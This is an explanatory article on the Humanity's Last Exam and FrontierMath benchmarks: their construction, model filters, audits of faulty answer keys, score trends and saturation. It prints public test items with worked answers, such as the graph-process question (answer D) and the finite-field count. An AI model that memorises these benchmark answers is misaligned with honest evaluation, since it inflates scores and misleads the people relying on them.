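# Expert-written benchmarks for frontier AI: Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and their critics

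## How the two tests were built

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath are benchmarks for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. HLE has 2,500 public questions in dozens of subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet, plus a private set. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization concerned with large-scale risks from AI, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures what language models can do, built FrontierMath, which consists of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. Both projects took shape in the autumn of 2024 and offered specialists money for their questions.

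The builders wanted harder questions because the leading models were already scoring near the top of the old tests. MMLU, the standard test of general knowledge, covers a broad range of academic subjects. Models had once done no better on it than random guessing, but within a few years, when *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) described the new test, the leading models all scored above 90%. Specialists call this saturation, meaning that the best models score so similarly, near the maximum, that the test no longer separates them. It can happen quickly. In Scale AI's announcement of the first HLE results, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, recalled that when he released a set of competition mathematics problems in 2021, the best model scored under 10%. Three years later, scores had passed 90%.

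Besides difficult questions, a benchmark needs a sound answer key, the reference answers used to mark a model's answers. It also needs protection from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, because a model trained on the answers may repeat them. The usual safeguard is a held-out set of questions or solutions that the builders keep from model developers, which lets the builders check a score independently.

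### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam began in September 2024 with a public appeal from the Center for AI Safety, *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*. It offered a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, and people with more accepted questions would be listed higher. The appeal advised that question writers should be at least doctoral students or have five years in a technical job, because undergraduates' questions had proved too easy for the models. It also ruled out questions on weapons and virology. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed to the exam.

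About three quarters of the questions in the final set are exact-match, meaning the model must produce a short answer. The rest are multiple-choice, with five or more options. About 14% of the questions include an image. Authors supplied an answer and a detailed solution with each question.

A submission first had to pass a model filter, which admits a question only if current AI models fail it. The submission site tested each question on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also tested text-only questions on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. Every model had to fail an exact-match question, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. Elsewhere in the paper, Phan and colleagues describe the multiple-choice rule slightly differently, saying that the models must do worse than chance on average. The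 site logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

This kind of filter measures difficulty only for the few models tested at the time. It also lets mistakes through, because when the author's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong and the question passes the filter. Catching these mistakes therefore depended heavily on the human reviewers. They all had graduate degrees in their fields, and many of their colleagues had written the questions.

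In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, on a scale from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch). Reviewers were told to look for roughly graduate-level questions with a single objectively correct answer that a web search would not turn up. Questions that asked for a proof or an explanation, or about what is ethical, scored zero. Hard trivia was acceptable. Question writers received the comments and could revise. In the second round, the organizers and the most thorough first-round reviewers chose the final set, marking down questions that were hard only because they required a calculator or a computer program.

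Checking answers was a smaller part of the reviewers' job. They had to consider whether an answer made sense for the question, but they did not have to verify the full solution if this would take more than five minutes. The organizers estimated that an entire review would take three to five minutes. Few doctoral-level problems can be checked that quickly, so at this stage the answer key depended largely on the question writers' own solutions.

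Checking continued after release. Scale AI announced an exam of 3,000 questions, while its leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 2,700 public questions and an unstated number of private ones. The organizers ran a bug bounty until 21 March 2025, paying outsiders who reported serious errors. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine but wrongly without one, and removed those that a person could easily find online. They replaced some of the removed questions with reserve questions and finalized the public set at 2,500 on 3 April 2025. They made a second private set from thousands of late submissions.

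To run the exam, a tester asks the model for an explanation, a final answer and its confidence from 0% to 100%. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then checks whether the final answer matches the key. It is instructed to ignore the reasoning and to allow for equivalent expressions and small numerical differences.

One of the published samples comes from Marc Roth, a computer scientist whom Queen Mary University of London lists among the top-50 prize winners. It concerns graphs, that is, sets of points with lines joining some of them. A random process holds one line at a time, with its two ends labeled 0 and 1. At each step it picks one end at random, keeps the other where it is, and moves the picked end to a random neighbor of the kept one. The question is for which class of graphs this process always settles, whatever its starting point, into a state where every labeled line is equally likely.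 The options are:

- A: all non-bipartite regular graphs
- B: all connected cubic graphs
- C: all connected graphs
- D: all connected non-bipartite graphs
- E: all connected bipartite graphs

In a regular graph every point has the same number of neighbors, and in a cubic graph that number is three. A graph is bipartite if its points fall into two groups with lines running only between the groups.

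Phan and colleagues print the question without its answer, but a short argument gives D. Suppose the kept end has *d* neighbors. The chance of any particular move is then 1/2 × 1/*d*, and the chance of the reverse move is the same, because the kept end has not changed. An even spread over all labeled lines therefore stays even on every graph. The answer then depends on whether the process can reach every labeled line from every other. It cannot in a bipartite graph, because end 0 never leaves the group in which it started, or in a graph made of separate pieces, because the process cannot leave its piece. In a connected graph that is not bipartite, it can reach every labeled line, and it cannot get stuck in a repeating cycle because it sometimes stays put.

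The process in the question is easy to confuse with a better-known one, the random walk from point to point, which spreads evenly only on regular graphs. Someone who remembers that result will lean towards A, but A is wrong because it includes graphs in separate pieces. Marking is easy because the judge only has to check for the letter D. A model that guesses at random has a one in five chance of being right.

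Other questions test narrow factual knowledge and require hardly any reasoning. One asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's benchmark has a narrower subject than Humanity's Last Exam and stricter requirements for the form of an answer. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced it in *FrontierMath* on 8 November 2024 as the work of more than 60 mathematicians, including professors and writers of questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and called them extremely challenging. He thought the only way to solve them in the near term, short of finding an expert in the right area, was to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, with AI and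 algebra software.

Each FrontierMath problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a computer program could check. This restricts answers to definite objects such as a whole number, a matrix or an algebraic expression. The problems also had to be "guessproof", with less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics, which is why many answers are very large numbers. Other mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity, difficulty and resistance to shortcuts, and a random sample went through a second review.

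Epoch AI paid its question writers by contract and did not hold a contest. Its recruitment notice, preserved in Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offered full-time writers $2,000 a month plus a bonus based on the number and difficulty of their questions, starting at $300 per question.

The original base set had 300 problems in three tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* defines these as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. In 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, and used a model filter similar to HLE's. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that an author earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. Contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement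 and discussed their problems only on the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary e-mail and contaminate the set.

Thirty mathematicians finished Tier 4 at a weekend meeting in Berkeley in May 2025. Epoch AI had asked each of them to bring a problem that tested a technique from their own research. They then worked with colleagues in neighboring fields to make the problems harder for current AI, and a panel of judges assessed the results. The participants worked in groups of six and in two days found ten problems that the AI model they tested could not solve. The complete set then had 350 problems. A correction in June 2026 reduced it to 338, with 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

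Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* allows a model to reason at length and run Python programs, with standard mathematical libraries available and a limit of 30 seconds per run. The model can use up to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), counting both input and output, but the system forces it to submit at 660,000. It submits a Python function called `answer()`, which takes no input and must return the result within 30 seconds. A correct result earns one point, and anything else, including no submission, earns zero.

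Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* has five public examples with solutions. The one with the lowest difficulty rating is to count the nonzero solutions, up to scaling, of the equation x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 over the finite field with 5¹⁸ elements. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and "up to scaling" means proportional solutions count as one. This field has almost four trillion elements, so trying every possibility would involve about 10²⁵ pairs of elements, which no computer could check in the time allowed.

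The way in is a theorem of algebraic geometry, part of the Weil conjectures. For a curve of this kind, the number of solutions over the field with 5ⁿ elements is

5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ),

where the six α's are fixed complex numbers of absolute value √5. They come in three conjugate pairs, so three counts are enough to determine them. A short program can do the counting for the small fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements, and it finds 6, 26 and 126 solutions. Each count is exactly 5ⁿ + 1, so the sum in brackets is zero for n = 1, 2 and 3. This forces the α's to be the six solutions of α⁶ = −125. For n = 18 each of them contributes (−125)³ = −5⁹, and the total becomes 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1, or 3,814,708,984,376.

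Continuing the pattern 6, 26, 126 gives 5¹⁸ + 1, which is wrong. A solver who knows the theorem needs only a few lines of algebra and can submit the answer as a one-line function. The marking program checks only whether the number the function returns matches the key, not how the model found it. At the other end of the scale, the hardest public example asks for seven decimal places of a density of prime numbers that nobody had computed in the literature. Its solution takes several pages of number theory, a chain of error estimates and a C++ program.

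### First scores and design choices

Models initially scored low on both tests. At HLE's launch, all the models scored under 10%. GPT-4o got 2.7%, and o1, the best of those that could also read images, got 8.0%. The paper's table also lists o3-mini, which got 13.4% on the text-only questions. The models often gave wrong answers with high stated confidence. On FrontierMath, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models, and none solved more than 2% of the problems.

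HLE's launch scores were low partly because its organizers had removed questions that models could answer, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute the points that models did score partly to luck and the randomness of model output, and warn against reading much into small changes near zero. Besiroglu and colleagues mention no such filter for the original FrontierMath problems, so the 2% score on FrontierMath is better evidence of what models could not do at the time.

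The builders otherwise made similar choices. They required original questions from experts, kept the material private while collecting it, and insisted on short answers that a machine can mark. This format makes testing cheap and consistent, but it leaves out proofs and explanations, which make up much of what mathematicians and other scholars produce.

The two tests differ in how much they make public. HLE's organizers released 2,500 questions with their answers, so anyone can run the exam or dispute an answer. This raises the risk of contamination. The main defense is a set of private questions, although as of August 2025 Scale AI was reporting no scores on them. Epoch AI has published twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems. Because the rest are not online, it can let models search the web during a test, as it did in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has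 most of the problems and solutions. Other outsiders have to trust Epoch AI that the 326 unpublished problems are sound.

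## How many of the answers were wrong

Reviewers have found faults in a large share of the questions in both tests. Estimates for Humanity's Last Exam range from about 15% to 29%, depending on the subject and on what the reviewers counted as a fault. Epoch AI first estimated that about 5% of FrontierMath's problems had errors, but eventually corrected or removed 42% of the problems. One cause is that such questions are hard to check, and another is the model filter.

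### Why a model filter collects faulty questions

The filter removes sound questions that the models can solve but keeps questions with a wrong answer key, so it raises the share of faulty questions.

Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. Of the 950 sound questions the models solve 760, which leaves 190. All 50 faulty questions pass as well. The accepted set then has 240 questions, of which about 21% are faulty, although only 5% of the submissions were. In general, if a share *e* of submissions has a wrong key, the models solve a share *p* of the sound ones, and wrong-key questions always pass, the faulty share after filtering is

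e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − p)).

The share grows as the models improve. With *e* still at 5%, it is about 10% when the models solve half of the sound questions and just over 50% when they solve 95%. Checking the answers therefore matters more when questions are filtered against stronger models.

The formula divides by the share of submissions that pass. For HLE, that share was roughly 19%, or about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts. If 5% of all attempts had wrong answer keys, about 27% of the questions that passed would have been faulty.

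These figures are only illustrative, because the 5% is an assumption and HLE's attempts may include several versions of the same question. A model can also make the same mistake as a question's author, in which case the filter rejects the faulty question. Later review lowers the faulty share further. If reviewers in the first example caught half of the 50 faulty questions and kept all the sound ones, the share would fall to about 12%. Discarding questions for being dull or too easy would not have the same effect, because it removes both sound and faulty ones. HLE's five-minute reviews could easily have missed many wrong answer keys.

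MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, is a rough comparison because its compilers did not screen for questions that language models got wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder, who ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions. They found 63 wrong keys, about 1.2% of the questions tested. The true figure may be higher, because all 63 came from the 69 disputed questions, and on others the models may have given the same wrong answer as the key.

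### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, published the first prominent audit in July 2025. Its staff had found some of HLE's questions puzzling, so they and a team of biology and chemistry experts compared the answers and explanations with published research. They concluded that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted the answers to 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of vetted questions. FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models would fail.

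Some of the faults FutureHouse reported were plain mistakes. One question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. The answer key says one hour, which can be checked against the source it cites, the United States Pharmacopeia's standards for medicines. FutureHouse read the one-hour limit as applying only to vials, and an independent expert agreed that the contents of an ampule must be used immediately.

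Other cases are harder to classify. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The listed answer is oganesson, an artificial element in the same column of the periodic table as helium and neon. Scientists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists think it too reactive to count as noble, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A chemist might reasonably answer radon, the rarest noble gas in nature. The question's writer presumably wanted to catch people who forget the artificial element. If so, the listed answer is defensible, but the question mostly tests whether a model can guess what the writer had in mind. FutureHouse also dismissed the question as trivia, although HLE's rules allowed hard trivia.

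An error rate therefore depends on whether it counts only wrong answers or also disputed answers and trick questions. In a reply added to a revised version of their paper by September 2025, Phan and colleagues reported that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall, and on about 18% in a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They said the latter rate would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, which they described as close to FutureHouse's method. They considered such disagreement normal for difficult expert-level tests and noted that physicians often disagree about complex health topics.

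The 25% is just below FutureHouse's margin of error (25.3% to 32.7%), so much of the gap between 18% and 29% may come from the counting rule. The comparison is only approximate, because the reply included health questions and measured experts' opinions, while FutureHouse looked for conflicts with the literature.

Requiring more than one objection keeps a single mistaken reviewer from discrediting a correct but obscure answer. But it also lets a wrong answer stand when only one reviewer knows enough to spot the mistake, which could happen often in a test of such specialized knowledge. Even by the lowest figure, 15.4%, reviewers disputed roughly one question in seven.

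### HLE-Verified

The most extensive audit comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They judged 668 sound as released, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain.

The review had two stages. First, outside specialists judged each question's problem, answer and explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the key. In-house experts then decided which questions to accept unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams proposed repairs to the faulty questions, and AI models suggested others. The in-house experts chose or combined these repairs, which had to preserve what each question was meant to test.

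More than 668 questions, or 27%, had correct answers, because many of the revisions fixed only the explanation, which plays no part in marking. The uncertain group includes questions that the reviewers lacked the expertise or sources to settle. The reviewers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and treated questions in fields with less clear-cut answers, such as the humanities, as uncertain.

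The test scores give a better idea of how many faults mattered. Zhai and colleagues ran the models five times on the text-only questions, before and after the revision, and averaged the results. They summarize the gain as 7 to 10 percentage points overall and 30 to 40 on questions whose problem or answer they had changed. The table shows the models' scores in percent.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
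|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues probably changed the problem or the answer in about a quarter of the text-only questions. Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives this share, if scores on the unchanged questions stayed the same. The result is 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95 / 38.04) and four other models, 24% for Qwen3-Max and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of the changes must have been minor, since the models had already scored between 8% and 20% on the original versions of these questions.

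Their examples also differ in kind. In one mathematics question, the original answer was simply wrong. The question asks for the dimension of H⁰(ℙⁿ, Ω¹(2)), a space of differential forms on *n*-dimensional projective space. A standard result, the Euler sequence, reduces this to a subtraction, (n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2, which equals n(n + 1)/2. The original key had a different formula, which failed even for small values of *n*.

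A computer science question is more debatable. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second, usually smaller model draft text that the main model then accepts or rejects. The question asks how often the main model would accept the draft if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100%, which is reasonable for real machines because the hardware computes the probabilities slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows in theory from the algorithm when the probabilities are identical.

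Alibaba has an interest in the results because its models compete with others in the table. The scores show no obvious favoritism, since its Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, slightly less than the average of 9.0. A bigger concern is that AI models helped to find and repair the faults. Human experts made the final decisions, but the models could still have pulled the new key towards answers that models tend to give, and so raised all the scores. The authors treated the models' output only as supporting evidence, and did not take agreement between models as proof of a correct answer.

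The revision also affects the early finding that models give wrong answers to HLE questions with high confidence, because some of those answers were probably right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Across all questions it fell only from 45 to 36, so the model was still overconfident.

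### The correction of FrontierMath

The first estimate for FrontierMath was much lower. In their November 2024 announcement, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. They compared this with the error rates of other major machine learning benchmarks and promised more review and larger rewards for people who found errors.

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released a corrected version, v2, on 12 June. It corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. These 147 problems were 42% of the original 350.

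The 42% may include less serious faults than the "fatal" ones in the May notice. A correction can also change a problem's wording without changing its answer. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI corrected the wording of one of its public problems after several models had correctly answered the problem as written, which was not the problem the author had intended.

Epoch AI does not explain in its notices about the review why the first estimate was so low. One likely reason is that a second reviewer finds only some of the errors. If the true rate was already 42% in 2024, the second reviewers found about one error in eight, which is plausible for problems that take specialists hours or days. But the comparison is rough, because Epoch AI added many problems after the first estimate and may have counted smaller faults in 2026.

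The model filter does not fully explain the errors. Epoch AI used a filter for Tier 4 and described none for the original problems, but it corrected or removed 38% of Tier 4 and 43% of Tiers 1–3. Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so this difference means little. The high rate in Tiers 1–3 does suggest that very hard questions can have many errors even without a filter, because few people can check them.

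Tier 4 shows how much such errors can affect a score. The reported score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose from 35% on v1 to 73% on v2. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) list the same instructions, token limits and software. Epoch AI had raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, but that was before GPT-5.5 came out. Epoch AI does not say whether it reran GPT-5.5 on every problem or only on the corrected ones.

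The scores cover only the private problems, of which there were 48 in v1 and 41 in v2, so GPT-5.5 went from 17 correct answers to 30. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, removing them would alone have raised its score from 35% to 41%. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems in v1 and solved them all in v2, it would have reached 29 out of 41, or 71%. The removals and corrections can explain nearly all of the rise, but only on these most favorable assumptions. At least one of the extra correct answers must have had another cause, such as ordinary variation between runs.

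A more cautious estimate starts from the 29 private problems that Epoch AI did not change. If all 17 of GPT-5.5's original correct answers were among them, it had solved 59% of these problems. At the same rate, it would solve about seven of the 12 corrected problems and score about 59% on v2, which would account for 24 points of the 38-point increase. The corrected problems may also have been easier for the models than the rest, because an AI-assisted review most easily finds a wrong answer key when a model already has the right answer. Chance also matters, since a score of 73% on 41 problems has a standard error of about 7 points.

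### Rankings and absolute scores

In the builders' defense, correcting the errors barely changed the ranking of the models. In the HLE-Verified table, all seven models keep their order on the full set, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max are no longer tied. One would expect this if all the models lost marks to wrong answer keys at a similar rate.

The defense is weaker when scores are close. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Stanford University (2025), in an account of research on faulty benchmarks, warns that errors can promote weaker models and penalize better ones, which may lead developers to direct money and research to the wrong models. A small fix to Tier 4 in January 2026 also affected models unevenly. Epoch AI found a faulty marking program for one problem and a faulty statement for another, each worth about two percentage points, and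 only OpenAI models had answered either problem correctly.

Scores can also be inaccurate even when the models' rankings are stable. GPT-5.5 appeared to fail almost two thirds of the problems on the original Tier 4 but solved nearly three quarters on the corrected version. If all 19 faults would have made a correct solver lose the point, a perfect mathematician could have scored only about 60% on the original. A higher score on v2 than on v1 is therefore not by itself evidence of AI progress.

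Other benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. In October 2026 Epoch AI began to audit benchmarks more widely in a project called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the project as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch labels each benchmark "verified", "flawed" or "not enough info".

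## How long the tests stayed hard, and what a high score shows

FrontierMath stayed hard for less than two years. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems in Tier 4, the research-level set. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has lasted somewhat longer, and the best score that month was 65%. By then the makers of both tests were working on replacements.

### Scores from launch to late 2026

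In November 2024 no model solved more than 2% of the original FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 was added in 2025. That July, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that the best score on it was 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems, by OpenAI's o4-mini. Epoch AI had paid authors for problems that o4-mini could not solve, which partly explains its low score, but Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored zero. In October 2025 Epoch AI tested three slower and more expensive systems by hand through their web apps. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13%, one problem ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In the first half of 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on Tiers 1–3, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

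All these scores are for v1, whose faulty problems lowered them. On the corrected v2, Digital Applied (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026, and level with GPT-5.5 Pro at about 87% on Tiers 1–3. In September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported Tier 4 scores of 97.6% for the new model and 87.8% for Fable 5. OpenAI, which has access to many of the problems, said its model "saturates" Tier 4.

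HLE scores rose more steadily. When the test launched in early 2025, the best model that could read images scored 8.0%. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, an early leaderboard, the top model scored 18.8%, about twice the runner-up's score. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, reports 25.3% for GPT-5. Its table lists GPT-5 separately from models released before the test, because later developers had access to the public questions. In January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). That spring, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 53.1% on the website LLM Stats. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had 65.0% in OpenAI's comparison, against 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra.

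The testers used different settings, so these figures are a better guide to the overall trend than to any single step. Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8% in OpenAI's comparison, which let the models use tools, but 55.5% on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Similarly, for FrontierMath, Epoch AI warns that OpenAI's early results for o3 and o3-mini may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used stronger software, more computing time or a different subset of the problems (180 instead of 290).

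Phan and colleagues forecast this rise fairly well. In their HLE preprint, they thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was a few months too early. The *Nature* version leaves out the forecast.

Expectations for FrontierMath were vaguer. At launch, Epoch AI expected the benchmark to become "increasingly valuable as AI systems advance", but didn't say for how long. Terence Tao had thought that, in the near term, solving the hardest problems would take at least a graduate student working with AI. Nineteen months later, models were solving most of them without human help.

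Epoch AI also underestimated how much of its test was solvable. In October 2025, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that GPT-5 had made 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had failed in all 32 earlier runs, and solved none. Pooling the runs of every model it had tested, Epoch AI estimated that together they would solve less than 70% of the problems, even with more attempts. Eight months later, single models scored 87%. Newer models explain some of the difference, but some of the problems that had seemed out of reach probably had wrong answer keys, so even correct solutions would have been marked wrong.

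### HLE-Diamond

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 HLE questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%.

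The two leaders tie at 78% on the reasoning questions and differ only on the knowledge questions, where Opus 5.5 scores 58% and Astra 50%. This suggests that HLE outlasted FrontierMath partly because a model can't work out facts such as how many tendons a bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, as it can the answer to a mathematics problem. HLE-Diamond also still separates weaker models from strong ones. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in the index, scores 37%.

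### Do some tests resist saturation?

After the same update, tests with private questions or held-out answers made up 60% of the index. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They examined, among other things, whether keeping questions private makes a test useful for longer.

Their measure of saturation compares the best model with the fifth best. If *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the two scores, written as fractions, then

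R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m],

and the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from S = 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

The number *m* would normally be the number of questions, *n*. Akhtar and colleagues use √n by default, because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions and their standard errors would otherwise be tiny. This choice can greatly change S. If the best model scores 50% and the fifth 45% on a 2,500-question test like HLE, using √n makes *m* 50, SE about 0.10, R about 0.50 and S about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Using *n* makes *m* 2,500, SE 0.014, R about 3.5 and S practically zero.

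Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the discount by removing it. The benchmarks ranked in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category (the index has five). The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

It also leaves out half of the study's definition, which requires the top models to score alike and close to the maximum the test allows. The index uses the best score so far in place of that maximum, so a test on which every model is stuck at 50% can count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation and concede that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. FrontierMath Tier 4 shows the opposite problem. The five models with scores in OpenAI's September table range from 73.2% to 97.6%. With 41 problems, that gives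 an S of about 0.18, which is low saturation even though the leading model has only one problem left to solve.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. Saturation was similar for the 56 public and 4 private benchmarks, and for multiple-choice and open-ended tests. Benchmarks that experts assembled were less saturated than others of a similar age.

The result for private tests is weak because the study included only four of them. If privacy made no difference, all four would still escape saturation by chance about 6% of the time, given that 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Finding all four unsaturated would therefore not have been convincing evidence that privacy helps, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit.

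The result for expert-written tests has a different weakness. The crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample were older on average, and older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. Comparing tests of similar age reduces this problem but leaves few benchmarks in each group. The effect of age is modest, though. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% are saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend is not statistically significant.

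One of the study's examples of an expert-made test that had stayed hard is ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. In September 2026, all five models with scores in OpenAI's table were between 97.5% and 98.5% on its first version. FrontierMath was both private and expert-written, but the best score on its Tier 4 rose from 6% to 98% in 14 months, helped by the corrections. Expert authors may keep a test hard for longer, but these two cases suggest not much longer.

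### The "last exam" claim

Phan and colleagues claimed less for Humanity's Last Exam than its name suggests. In their preprint, they called it "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", where "closed-ended" means that each question has one known answer. They added that it might be the last academic exam models need but was "far from the last benchmark for AI".

The *Nature* version, published in January 2026, is more modest. It calls HLE "an expert-level closed-ended academic benchmark". The title no longer includes the full name, and after the abstract the paper uses the abbreviation, noting that the test was "originally defined as Humanity's Last Exam". The paper now also aims to hasten the move to benchmarks for more open-ended abilities. *Don't Panic* (2026), an article from Texas A&M, a contributor's university, assures readers that the test's "apocalyptic name" does not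 mean the end of human relevance.

Critics object more to what people infer from the scores. The University of Sydney article argues that rising scores do not mean models are approaching human intelligence, only that they have got better at the kinds of questions in the exam. It says the benchmark "has become a target to optimise against". On this view, people who study for a test also come to understand the subject, while a model only gets better at the test. The article recommends measures of practical usefulness such as OpenAI's GDPval, which uses real work products, including project documents and data analyses.

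The builders accept much of this. Both versions of the paper say that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not alone suggest that a model can do research independently or has artificial general intelligence. They also say that HLE does not test open-ended research or creative problem-solving. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports the same caution from experts about Gemini 3's 48.4% score.

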